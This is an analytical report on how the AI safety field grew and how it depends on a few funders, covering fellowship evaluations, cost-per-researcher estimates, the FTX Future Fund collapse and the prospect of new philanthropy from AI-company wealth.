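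## How fast the field grew, and how much of it the funding caused

Organisations that Open Philanthropy funded usually produced visible results within about two years. The longer delays often came earlier, between someone describing a gap in print and a funder paying an organisation to fill it.

| Case | Gap named | First grant | First people at work | First documented outside effect | Gap to grant | Grant to effect |
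|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2016 | 2019 | 2019 | By 2021: citations in White House and Senate reports | 3 years | 2 years |
| GovAI | 2016 | 2017, to its Oxford host | 2016, at Yale | 2018: a research agenda for the field | 1 year | 1 year |
| Horizon | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | By 2023: a fellow's work on the federal COVID-19 response | 2 years | 2 years |
| MATS | 2016 | 2021–22 | 2021–22 | 2023: Apollo Research founded | 5–6 years | 1–2 years |
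| Resolution | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | None by December 2026 | 1 year | Not yet known |

The 2016 dates refer to Karnofsky's essays, the 2019 date to 80,000 Hours' article on careers in US policy, and the 2025 date to Open Philanthropy's $40 million call, which included theoretical research. Each lag could be off by most of a year. All five organisations in the table survived, so it leaves out any that took a grant and achieved nothing.

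Placing people in government was probably the fastest tactic, counting from the day they started work. A fellow joins an office that already has a budget and a task, while CSET had to hire researchers and earn a reputation before officials would cite it. Open Philanthropy's first fellows began in summer 2022, and by the end of 2023 Zwetsloot could describe what one of them had achieved. But that achievement had nothing to do with AI and was smaller than building a think tank.

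GovAI seems even faster, but its researchers were already working at Yale before the grant to its Oxford host. The claim that the 2018 agenda "helped define and shape" the field also comes from GovAI itself. The $15 million foundation that grew out of its 2020 paper on cooperative AI would be a stricter test, and by that measure, the lag was three years or more.

AI Safety Camp was training alignment researchers before MATS existed. It began in 2018 and puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. It has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026).

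### Counting people and organisations

The fullest public count, from September 2025, covers about 70 organisations doing technical safety research and 45 working on policy, governance and advocacy. Together they had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff. The analyst who made the count found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He had made a similar estimate in 2022.

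| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 620 | 27% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 490 | 70% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

These growth rates are probably too high, because the later search found organisations that the earlier one had missed. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for about 700 people at the sizes given in the list, not 400. If the field started from 700 people, it grew by only about 17% a year. That rate is probably too low, because it assumes that the older organisations did not grow, but GovAI, for example, doubled its staff between 2023 and 2025.

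The analyst also fitted curves to the data since 2010. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical staff by 21%, which is fast enough to double the staff in a little under four years. A straight line fitted the growth in non-technical staff well, although that growth sped up around 2023.

Individual entries can be badly wrong. Apart Research, a technical safety group, appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. CSET is listed with 20, but it had 63 full-time staff at the end of 2023. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said its figure should be about 18, not 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who study safety without using the label, so the true total is probably higher.

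Later figures are vaguer. In 2026 BlueDot Impact put the number of people working to make AI go well at "only a few thousand", but didn't say whom it counted. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. By comparison, the 2025 list gives 85 technical staff for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together.

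The field is small compared with the number of people training for it. Kairos and Constellation expect fellowships to train roughly 2,000 researchers in 2026, almost twice the staff of all the organisations on the 2025 list. Some will work elsewhere, and some will take another fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to a second one. The cost of bringing one of these people into the field includes both fellowships.

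### Growth after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public interest in AI surged. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments then gave AI a much higher priority and that prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio turned to safety. Many students and engineers would have become interested in AI safety then even if no foundation had funded it. ChatGPT's release is therefore a confounder, another possible cause of the growth that a funder would like to credit to its grants.

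Some of the growth came from governments. About 440 of the staff on the 2025 list worked at organisations founded after 2022, and 135 of them were at three bodies that governments set up and pay for: the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Philanthropy still contributed, since people such as Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI, were available when the British institute needed senior staff.

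Comparing the field's size with its earlier trend is not a reliable way to estimate the effect of grants. The analyst's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and he later counted 620. But his new list also has about 100 more technical people for 2022 than his first estimate did, so better searching could explain most of the difference. Even if the field did gain 136 more people than predicted, they could have joined because of ChatGPT, the grants or both.

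Grants and public interest also affected each other. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025, partly because there were more people and projects to fund. A simultaneous rise in grants and staff therefore doesn't show which caused the other. Training people before 2022 may also have done more good because ChatGPT later made officials want their advice.

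AI as a whole was growing too. CSET identified about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and February 2026. A field of around a thousand people could grow quickly just by attracting a small, constant share of a growing profession.

One way to deal with this is to compare people who went through a programme with people who did not, over the same years.

### The missing comparison groups

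Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI safety fellowship or course. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, checked what 17 programmes had made public about their results. The programmes included MATS, Horizon, ERA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp.

| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, randomised or not | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
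| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Funders may know more than they publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in reply to the audit that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal studies of his programme. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the funder's public argument for this kind of spending, relies on surveys, conversations and the reasoning that one person can bring in several others.

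Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Selection is imprecise enough that the two groups should be very similar. She cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made early in their careers and again later. The average rating changed little, but individual ratings rose or fell a good deal, and one of the two people who did best had first been rated "below average".

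Suppose that 18 months after the decision, 70% of the people just above the line work full-time on AI safety, compared with 50% of those just below it. The programme probably raised the rate by about 20 percentage points for people near the line. Both groups experienced the same surge of interest after ChatGPT, so the surge cannot explain the difference. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator. A programme could use this design with old application scores and public profiles, provided it had applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

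Most cohorts are too small for this comparison. With 60 people on each side of the line, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 17 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 37 points. Combining ten such cohorts would reduce the margin to about 5 points, which is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data.

MATS would be harder to study than most programmes. Its mentors choose their own fellows, so no single cutoff separates accepted from rejected applicants, and it had no central review of applications before summer 2026. Many rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. If some people in the comparison group later become fellows or join a similar programme, the comparison will understate the training's effect.

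It would also give little evidence about the strongest applicants. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, expected the best three participants in a group of 15 to matter more than the other 12 combined. None of those three would be near the line. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right about most of them, but even a small increase in the chance that one of them founds an organisation like Apollo could outweigh a programme's effect on everyone near the line.

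Another commenter suggested a randomised trial, in which MATS would choose by lottery among its best applicants in one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want the strongest fellows, that important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that advanced AI may be only a few years away. These objections are serious against a lottery but much weaker against Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses decisions programmes already made and takes no place away from anyone. ML4Good plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

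Kidd also said that MATS tries both to get people into the field sooner and to bring in people who would never have joined. A comparison group could test the first aim too, by measuring how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job.

### Before-and-after counts

Two programmes have published something weaker but still useful, a record of what participants were doing before and after.

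Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, looked at 101 participants from three of the camp's online rounds. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in related subjects left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. The researchers estimated that 5–10% of participants in a future round would do so.

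A camp for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000. If 5–10% of them became new researchers as a result, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 to $30,000. In a survey of former participants, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. A more cautious estimate assumes that none of the people who did not reply felt the same way, which makes the rate 4 in 249, or 1.6%, and the cost per new researcher about $38,000 to $188,000.

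The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research. Two of the firm's directors had attended the camp, and the report presents one of them as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Holton and Yagudin disclosed this. Holton, who led the investigation, had expected to find almost no real career changes. But the two had no comparison group, so they had to judge, person by person, who would have entered the field anyway.

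BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers a larger group, the 342 people offered places on its online course. When they applied, 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. BlueDot concluded that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. At about £440 a student, the course cost around £7,500 for each of those 20.

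ChatGPT appeared between the two measurements. If 25% of similar people who never took the course had also found jobs in the field by 2024, the course would have raised the rate by 11 percentage points and added about 38 people. If 35% had, it would have added only three or four. BlueDot received 450 applications for the course and could have roughly estimated the right figure by following the 108 applicants it did not offer a place, though they were presumably weaker candidates on average.

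BlueDot has since published less detail. Its website says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role and no explanation of how BlueDot calculated the figure.

### The cost of one additional person

A funder can calculate the cost of adding one person to the field by dividing the cost per fellow by the share of fellows who stay in the field and would otherwise be doing something else.

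A hypothetical programme trains 100 fellows at $150,000 each, for a total of $15 million, and 80 of them stay in the field. If 30% of those 80 would not have been in the field without the programme, it has added 24 people at a cost of $625,000 each.

| Share of retained fellows who would otherwise be elsewhere | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | $1,875,000 |
| 30% | 24 | $625,000 |
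| 60% | 48 | $312,500 |

The retention rate, which programmes do publish, matters much less. If it fell from 80% to 60%, the middle figure would rise to about $833,000. The cost changes sixfold between the top and bottom rows, and no programme has measured that share against a comparison group. The before-and-after counts give a rough estimate. BlueDot credited its course with about 19% of the people who had moved into AI safety (20 of 105), and the researchers who studied AI Safety Camp credited the camp with 38% of its newly published participants (8 of 21). Both programmes take people at an early stage. A fellowship that selects people already committed to the field could easily have a lower share.

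Even the right share would not show how many people the programme added to the field. If half of the 24 people took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the programme added 12 people at $1.25 million each. The closest thing to evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which had counted 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it was not otherwise considering. She suggests asking employers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

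The calculation also leaves out how much sooner people entered the field. In the middle row, 56 of the 80 people would have entered anyway, but if the fellowship brought each of them in six months sooner, it added 28 years of work. The 24 additional people would provide 480 years over 20-year careers, so the extra 28 would add only about 6%. But if only the next three years count, because transformative AI is close, the 24 people provide 72 years and the extra 28 add almost 40%. A funder who expects AI to advance quickly therefore has good reason to value a programme like MATS even if most of its fellows would have entered the field without it.

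### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and runs training, tried to take far more into account. It published models of seven programmes, several of which it ran itself. Four were for students and three were for professional researchers.

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is about making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. For each participant the models calculate

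*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

over 60 years. Here *s* is the weight for the type of job and *a* is ability. Inside the integral are hours of research, relevance, productivity, the discount for later work, and the chance of still being in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme gives each of ten undergraduates a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. The example assumes that all their work counts towards safety, and that none of it would without the programme. The programme therefore produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 expected research years, or 58 for every $1 million.

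The full models also discount work by 20% for each year it is delayed, because people who enter a small field early can influence its direction and because AI may advance quickly. With that discount, the 58-year career in the example, which begins two years after the programme, counts as about 2.9 years, and the result falls from 58 research years per $1 million to about 3.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
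|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
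| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| For comparison: paying one exceptional scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

One scientist can produce 84 research years in one year because the modellers assumed that this person is ten times as able as average and works on a subject ten times as relevant. The social event does so well because it cost about $15 a head, many of the guests were professors, and the modellers assumed that each guest's later research shifted very slightly towards safety. They said plainly that this shift and most of the other inputs were guesses. They also warned that social events are hard to expand, so spending $1 million on them may not produce 29,000 research years.

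Opinions about which research is useful affect the estimates even more than the discount does. The modellers found that switching between two plausible views could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

A discussion under the AI Safety Camp assessment shows how much such figures can change with the assumptions. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and worked for ten years, the camp seemed to produce 333 research years per $1 million. Applying the 20% discount and counting only half of the new researchers as scientists reduced the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before the researchers started work would have halved that.

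Programmes for people at similar career stages mostly rank in the same order however heavily later work is discounted. The main exception is the student group, which includes doctoral students who will soon be doing research. It ranks first among the four student programmes if later work is worth very little, and joint last if later work is worth at least as much as work today.

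## Dependence on a single funder

Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to most of the institutes, fellowships and advice services in AI safety. This helped them start quickly, since a single decision at the foundation could create a think tank. It also means that a change in the foundation's wealth, priorities or staffing can affect nearly every organisation in the field at once.

### Coefficient Giving's share

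In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, published a map of funding for work on AI risk. She attributes about $2.03 billion of a $2.88 billion total, or 70%, to Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2025) describes her as a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the "AI doom" ecosystem and who traces much of its money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism.

Her total combines past and projected grants, which could distort Coefficient Giving's share. For example, if $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's figure were projected and the other donors' figures included only past grants, its share of the money already given would be 55%.

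EA Crux Project estimates that Coefficient Giving provides about 60% of "external funding", which presumably excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. This estimate is also weak, because it relies on a total of $336 million since 2014, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone. The true share is probably between half and three-quarters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the better-known alternatives, recommended about a tenth as much in 2025 as Coefficient Giving committed.

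Economists make such shares easier to interpret by squaring each one, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equally large funders that would make the field just as concentrated. If one funder provides 70% of the money and a great many small donors provide the rest, the sum is about 0.49, which is equivalent to about two equally large funders. If the largest funder provides 60%, the equivalent is just under three.

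Older totals are no more reliable. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates of yearly spending: about $9 million in 2017, about $40 million in 2019, and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET in January 2019 exceeded the estimate for that entire year, so the estimate must either spread the grant over several years or leave it out. In such a small field, that choice alone could greatly change the largest funder's share.

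The figures for individual organisations are more reliable. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. It also provided 82% to 96% of CSET's money in the think tank's first five years. Open Philanthropy's known grants to GovAI equalled 77% of its spending in 2023, 58% in 2024 and at least 49% in 2025. These percentages are rough because some of the grants cover more than one year, but GovAI seems to have become less dependent while tripling its spending.

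The share of an organisation's income that comes from one funder matters most when that funder leaves. Suppose an organisation takes in and spends $1 million a month and has $6 million in reserve. If it loses a funder that provided half its income, the reserve will last a year. If that funder provided 90%, the reserve will last less than seven months. Lightcone Commons, an online platform for donors, says that the average charitable grant application takes more than six months.

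### How one funder's limits become the field's

A refusal does more damage when there are few other funders to apply to. If a good new project has a 30% chance of convincing any one funder, it will probably never start when there is only one. If there are five who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

By the same arithmetic, having more funders makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If each of five funders independently has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 41%, compared with 10% for a lone funder. When it is very unclear whether work will help or do harm, as with campaigning for a particular law, one careful funder may be safer than five. A single funder can also avoid paying two groups to do the same job.

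Applicants who depend on one funder have a strong reason to guess what it likes. Muehlhauser tried to discourage this in a 2024 statement about what Open Philanthropy did and did not fund. He wrote that its staff turned down the vast majority of the opportunities they saw, and that most guesses he had heard about why were wrong. They often declined good work because it suited another funder better or because they had other priorities that quarter.

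According to Muehlhauser, uncertainty about the risks was still why most of the AI money went to research and training people. His colleagues spent almost no time arguing for particular policies themselves, but they paid many others to develop and promote policies, sometimes opposing ones. They had also funded hundreds of people who disagreed with them about fundamental premises, including whether AI posed a risk of global catastrophe.

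This is decent evidence that disagreeing with the staff does not disqualify an applicant, but weaker evidence about how applicants behave. One person who replied to Muehlhauser guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce a group's chances of a grant. He gave no example, but such a belief can keep people quiet even if it is false.

Dependence on a single funder can also affect which research topics get support. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding in AI safety reward people for choosing less ambitious problems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied by asking which ambitious work he meant. Shlegeris thought that one such programme, the attempt to understand the inner workings of AI models, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. Other experts would strongly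 disagree. Several large funders can support both sides of such a disagreement, while a single funder may back whichever view its staff find more convincing.

Funders can seldom judge a safety group by its results. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter by Campos and Schiff, lists a lack of feedback loops among the sector's main challenges. A group that loses its main funder may therefore have little evidence to offer a new one beyond the opinions of people who know its work.

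A dominant funder's staffing problems also affect the rest of the field. One critic thought Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety. In reply, Favaloro admitted that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical safety grants, and he blamed the shortage partly on difficulty hiring people with technical expertise. Until he built a new team, most of the field's potential money for technical research depended on the number of proposals that a very small staff could read.

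In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide made grants for AI safety, and expected them to soon direct more than $1 billion a year. If half of them worked for one funder and it stopped hiring for a year, smaller funders would struggle to make up the shortfall even if they had the money.

A donor's reputation also spreads to its grantees. In 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Whether or not the charge was fair, it applied to hundreds of groups at once because they shared a few donors. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some organisations would do better with little or no money from Good Ventures, for instance because they wanted to avoid its connections to AI companies, but this is only possible for groups that can find other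 funders.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The disappearance of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 was the clearest test of what happens when a large funder is lost. The fund had opened that February with plans to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). Only part of this went to AI safety. One of the largest grants, $10 million, went to HelixNano, a start-up working on a universal COVID vaccine.

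On 10 November, as FTX was failing, the Future Fund's whole team resigned. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). Some grantees had hired people or left jobs because they had been promised money that they would never receive.

Others had received money and might have to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes reclaim payments it made beforehand, a process called clawback. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the charity's British and American arms paid the FTX estate a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. BERI, the charity through which Open Philanthropy had once funded GovAI, also returned all its FTX money.

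Effective Ventures was GovAI's legal sponsor when FTX collapsed, and it also housed other projects. It said the settlement meant these projects could raise money without donors worrying that their gifts would go to FTX's creditors. Before the settlement, a project could suffer from FTX's failure just because it shared a legal entity with an FTX grantee.

The collapse also affected people who had never dealt with FTX, because it increased the number of applicants to the remaining funders. Within days, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism for about a month. He said it would honour its existing commitments and still make some urgent grants, but would have to raise its standard for funding, so it might reject or give less to projects it would have funded before.

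Another reason Karnofsky gave for the higher bar was that Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. He said that Moskovitz owned less Meta stock than some people assumed and that the funder still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades. Even so, having two funders gave the field less protection than it seemed to, because a donor whose wealth came from social media and one whose wealth came from cryptocurrency had both become poorer in the same year.

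Readers of Karnofsky's announcement disagreed about how Open Philanthropy should respond to the Future Fund's collapse. One thought it should spend considerably more for about a year. Another argued that the people and ideas were as good as before, so each extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good, and suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. A more cautious reader said that FTX's approval did not prove a project was good, and preferred grants of about three months to help people move on. That reader also worried that founders might stop taking risks if nobody rescued any of them.

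Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost promised FTX funding, and from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It considered only projects in its own areas and did not promise to replace every grant. It later recorded $753,162 for individuals who needed help changing careers. That figure excludes its rescue grants to organisations, which it recorded separately.

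Other income can help an organisation keep working when a funder suspends payments, as a case outside AI safety shows. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, was expecting further payments in 2023 and 2024 from Building a Stronger Future, a foundation of the Bankman-Fried family. When the foundation put them on hold, ProPublica's leaders told staff that the work would continue with other resources. A new AI safety group with only one grant would have had no other resources to use.

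The collapse's effect on AI safety as a whole is harder to estimate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and the surge of interest that followed may have hidden a serious loss. Broad staff counts also leave out people who gave up on starting an organisation after losing a grant.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

A funder can also withdraw from part of a field while its total giving grows. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting some organisations and kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff still thought valuable. Open Philanthropy recommended grants but did not own the money. Good Ventures had approved nearly all of its recommendations, so outsiders had treated the two as one funder.

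Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors. Over the previous year it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them toward work on catastrophic risks, including to some organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. His colleagues regularly sent these donors good proposals that were unsuitable for Good Ventures. The donors rejected most of the individual recommendations, though he said the recommended groups often found funding in the end.

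A commenter thought this made the safety net sound stronger than it was. He estimated that Good Ventures still provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, or roughly $600 million a year. As an example of outside money, he considered a pooled project that received about $20 million a year from other donors. If Open Philanthropy deserved credit for half of that, or $10 million, it would take three such projects for outside money to reach 5% of the total. Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own AI governance team, and the commenter accepted that it could be much lower there, but neither published full accounts.

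They also disagreed about conservative groups. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. The timing was awkward, since Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Muehlhauser said Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors, but that his team had found only a few promising proposals in years of searching.

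The commenter answered that the people who could do such work were not applying, partly because of the funders' earlier choices. Muehlhauser would see few good proposals whether nobody suitable wanted to start a conservative AI policy group or suitable people did but assumed that the main donor would refuse them. To tell the difference, a funder would have to find people who had considered such work and ask why they did not try.

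Another reader argued that a donor this important should say clearly which areas it no longer funds. Someone who knows that an area has lost its main funder might earn money and donate to that area, or at least would not leave a job to found a group that depends on that funder. This seems right, and the donor would risk little beyond some criticism. The 2024 withdrawals show that a donor can unsettle a field without leaving it, and that an adviser with other clients can repair some of the damage.

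### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, whose grants had helped pay for the research behind the Nunn–Lugar Act, later became the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field because it had concluded that its programme on the materials needed for nuclear weapons was unlikely to reach its goal. A final round of grants gave organisations about two years to adjust.

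In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats. Interest in nuclear risk rose just as the field's largest private funder was leaving. A foundation considers whether its grants are working as well as how serious the danger is, so it can have defensible reasons for ending a programme and still leave at a bad time for the field.

MacArthur's grantees were better off than FTX's in that they had time to plan and did not have to return any money. But notice only gives organisations time to look for other donors, and there may not be any. The case suggests that depending on Good Ventures would be a problem for AI safety even if Good Ventures stayed rich and kept every promise. Coefficient Giving requires a minimum return on its grants, and it could one day decide that AI safety no longer offers that return.

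### New money from AI companies

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that he hoped for several more funders as large as Good Ventures. By late 2026 there was enough new wealth for such funders to exist. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

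Anthropic has separately promised a public benefit fund 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing's valuation. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programmes. For some early employees, each dollar they gave to charity was matched with three more. The foundation that controls OpenAI also holds 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026.

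Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, an amount he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The figure is a projection from a model that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

Even 2.5% of the $40 billion would give AI safety $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of the combined total would then fall to about half, and the other half would be spread across many donors if none of them gave more than a small part of it.

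It is uncertain how much of the money will go that way, because donors with similar beliefs can choose different causes. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety along with causes such as global health (The New Indian Express, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). The movement could soon receive tens of billions of dollars while still recovering from FTX, according to Dina's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026).

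Anthropic's own fund may do little for independent AI safety work. The company says that most of its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly related to AI's effects on jobs. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is not subject to the rule that American private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Its managers could spend heavily from its $75 billion soon or spend very little for years.

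Coefficient Giving's recent commitments show that a large increase in giving can go to causes other than AI safety. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the funder and Good Ventures will give $4.5 billion to global health programmes between 2026 and 2028. The main reason was that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to spend faster. The funder also expects many more donors to global health soon, so it wants to fund good programmes now and help them grow enough to use that later money. The same reasoning could apply to AI safety, but the decision also shows that two people still set the pace of spending at the field's largest funder.

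New donors could make the field less dependent on one source of wealth, but their grants could still reflect one set of opinions. Someone who has just become rich may have no staff and no knowledge of AI safety organisations, and would naturally ask people who know the field. Many of those people work at Coefficient Giving or trained there. If ten donors follow the same adviser, an applicant the adviser rejects will get no funding from any of them.

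### Splitting the bill

Shared funding platforms are meant to make it easier for new donors to give without hiring staff or joining Coefficient Giving. One such platform is Lightcone Commons, from Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the LessWrong forum. The platform's developers had earlier built software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another programme used to distribute over $100 million.

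The platform addresses the problem of donors waiting for each other to fund a project they all like. Investors want to be early because early shares are cheap, but a charitable donor would often prefer to be last, because if someone else funds the project first, the donor can spend the money on something that only they value. If every donor waits, the project may receive nothing.

Lightcone Commons makes donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each gives in that round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a project that needs $400,000, the first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000. Donors can see the applications before committing any money, simulate where it would go, and leave at any time.

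A donor who does not want to judge applications can let an evaluator decide. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, including one that has not applied. They receive 2% of the money donors allocate through them, and the platform takes another 3%.

This could help with the shortage of grantmakers, and a single application can reach several donors. But it reduces concentration most if donors pick different evaluators. If most donors choose the same two or three people, those people will have much of the power that Coefficient Giving's staff have now. Evaluators are also paid more when they direct more money, which rewards popularity among donors and not necessarily good judgement.

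Donors can leave the platform at any time, which makes it attractive to new donors but gives grantees little security. If the larger donor in the example left before the round ended, the smaller one would have to pay the whole $400,000 or let the project shrink. Donors are most likely to leave together when they have all lost money for the same reason.

### If AI companies lose their value

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen has a practical interest in the answer because he runs Manifund. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had a lot of money in AI.

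Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early the previous year, and that this was most of the foundation's portfolio. His claim is unverified, and he made it while accusing the field of serving Anthropic's interests. If he is roughly right, the field's current main funder and its likely new funders depend on the same company.

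Suppose a field receives $1 billion a year, AI companies lose 80% of their value, and donors whose wealth comes from those companies cut their giving by 80% too.

| Share of the field's money that depends on AI wealth | Money left after the crash |
|---|---|
| 30% | $760 million |
| 60% | $520 million |
| 90% | $280 million |

Replacing one donor with many adds little stability if the donors' fortunes rise and fall together. For *n* equally large donors, if the correlation between any two donors' giving is *r*, the group is about as stable as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent donors. With a correlation of 0.8, ten donors are about as stable as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred donors are only about as stable as 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, ten donors are about as stable as 3.6 independent ones.

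If share prices fell, giving would probably fall more slowly, because a foundation can spend its savings. Donors who had already sold some of their stock would also have more to give. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that shares from those investments, which are part of Coefficient Giving's exposure, will fund malaria nets. If those shares become worthless, the loss will reduce that charity's future income, not funding for AI safety.

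One of Chen's commenters thought a crash might not matter much, because funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. This is plausible if AI companies fail because their technology stops improving. Safety researchers would then have more time, and some of the companies' engineers might be looking for jobs.

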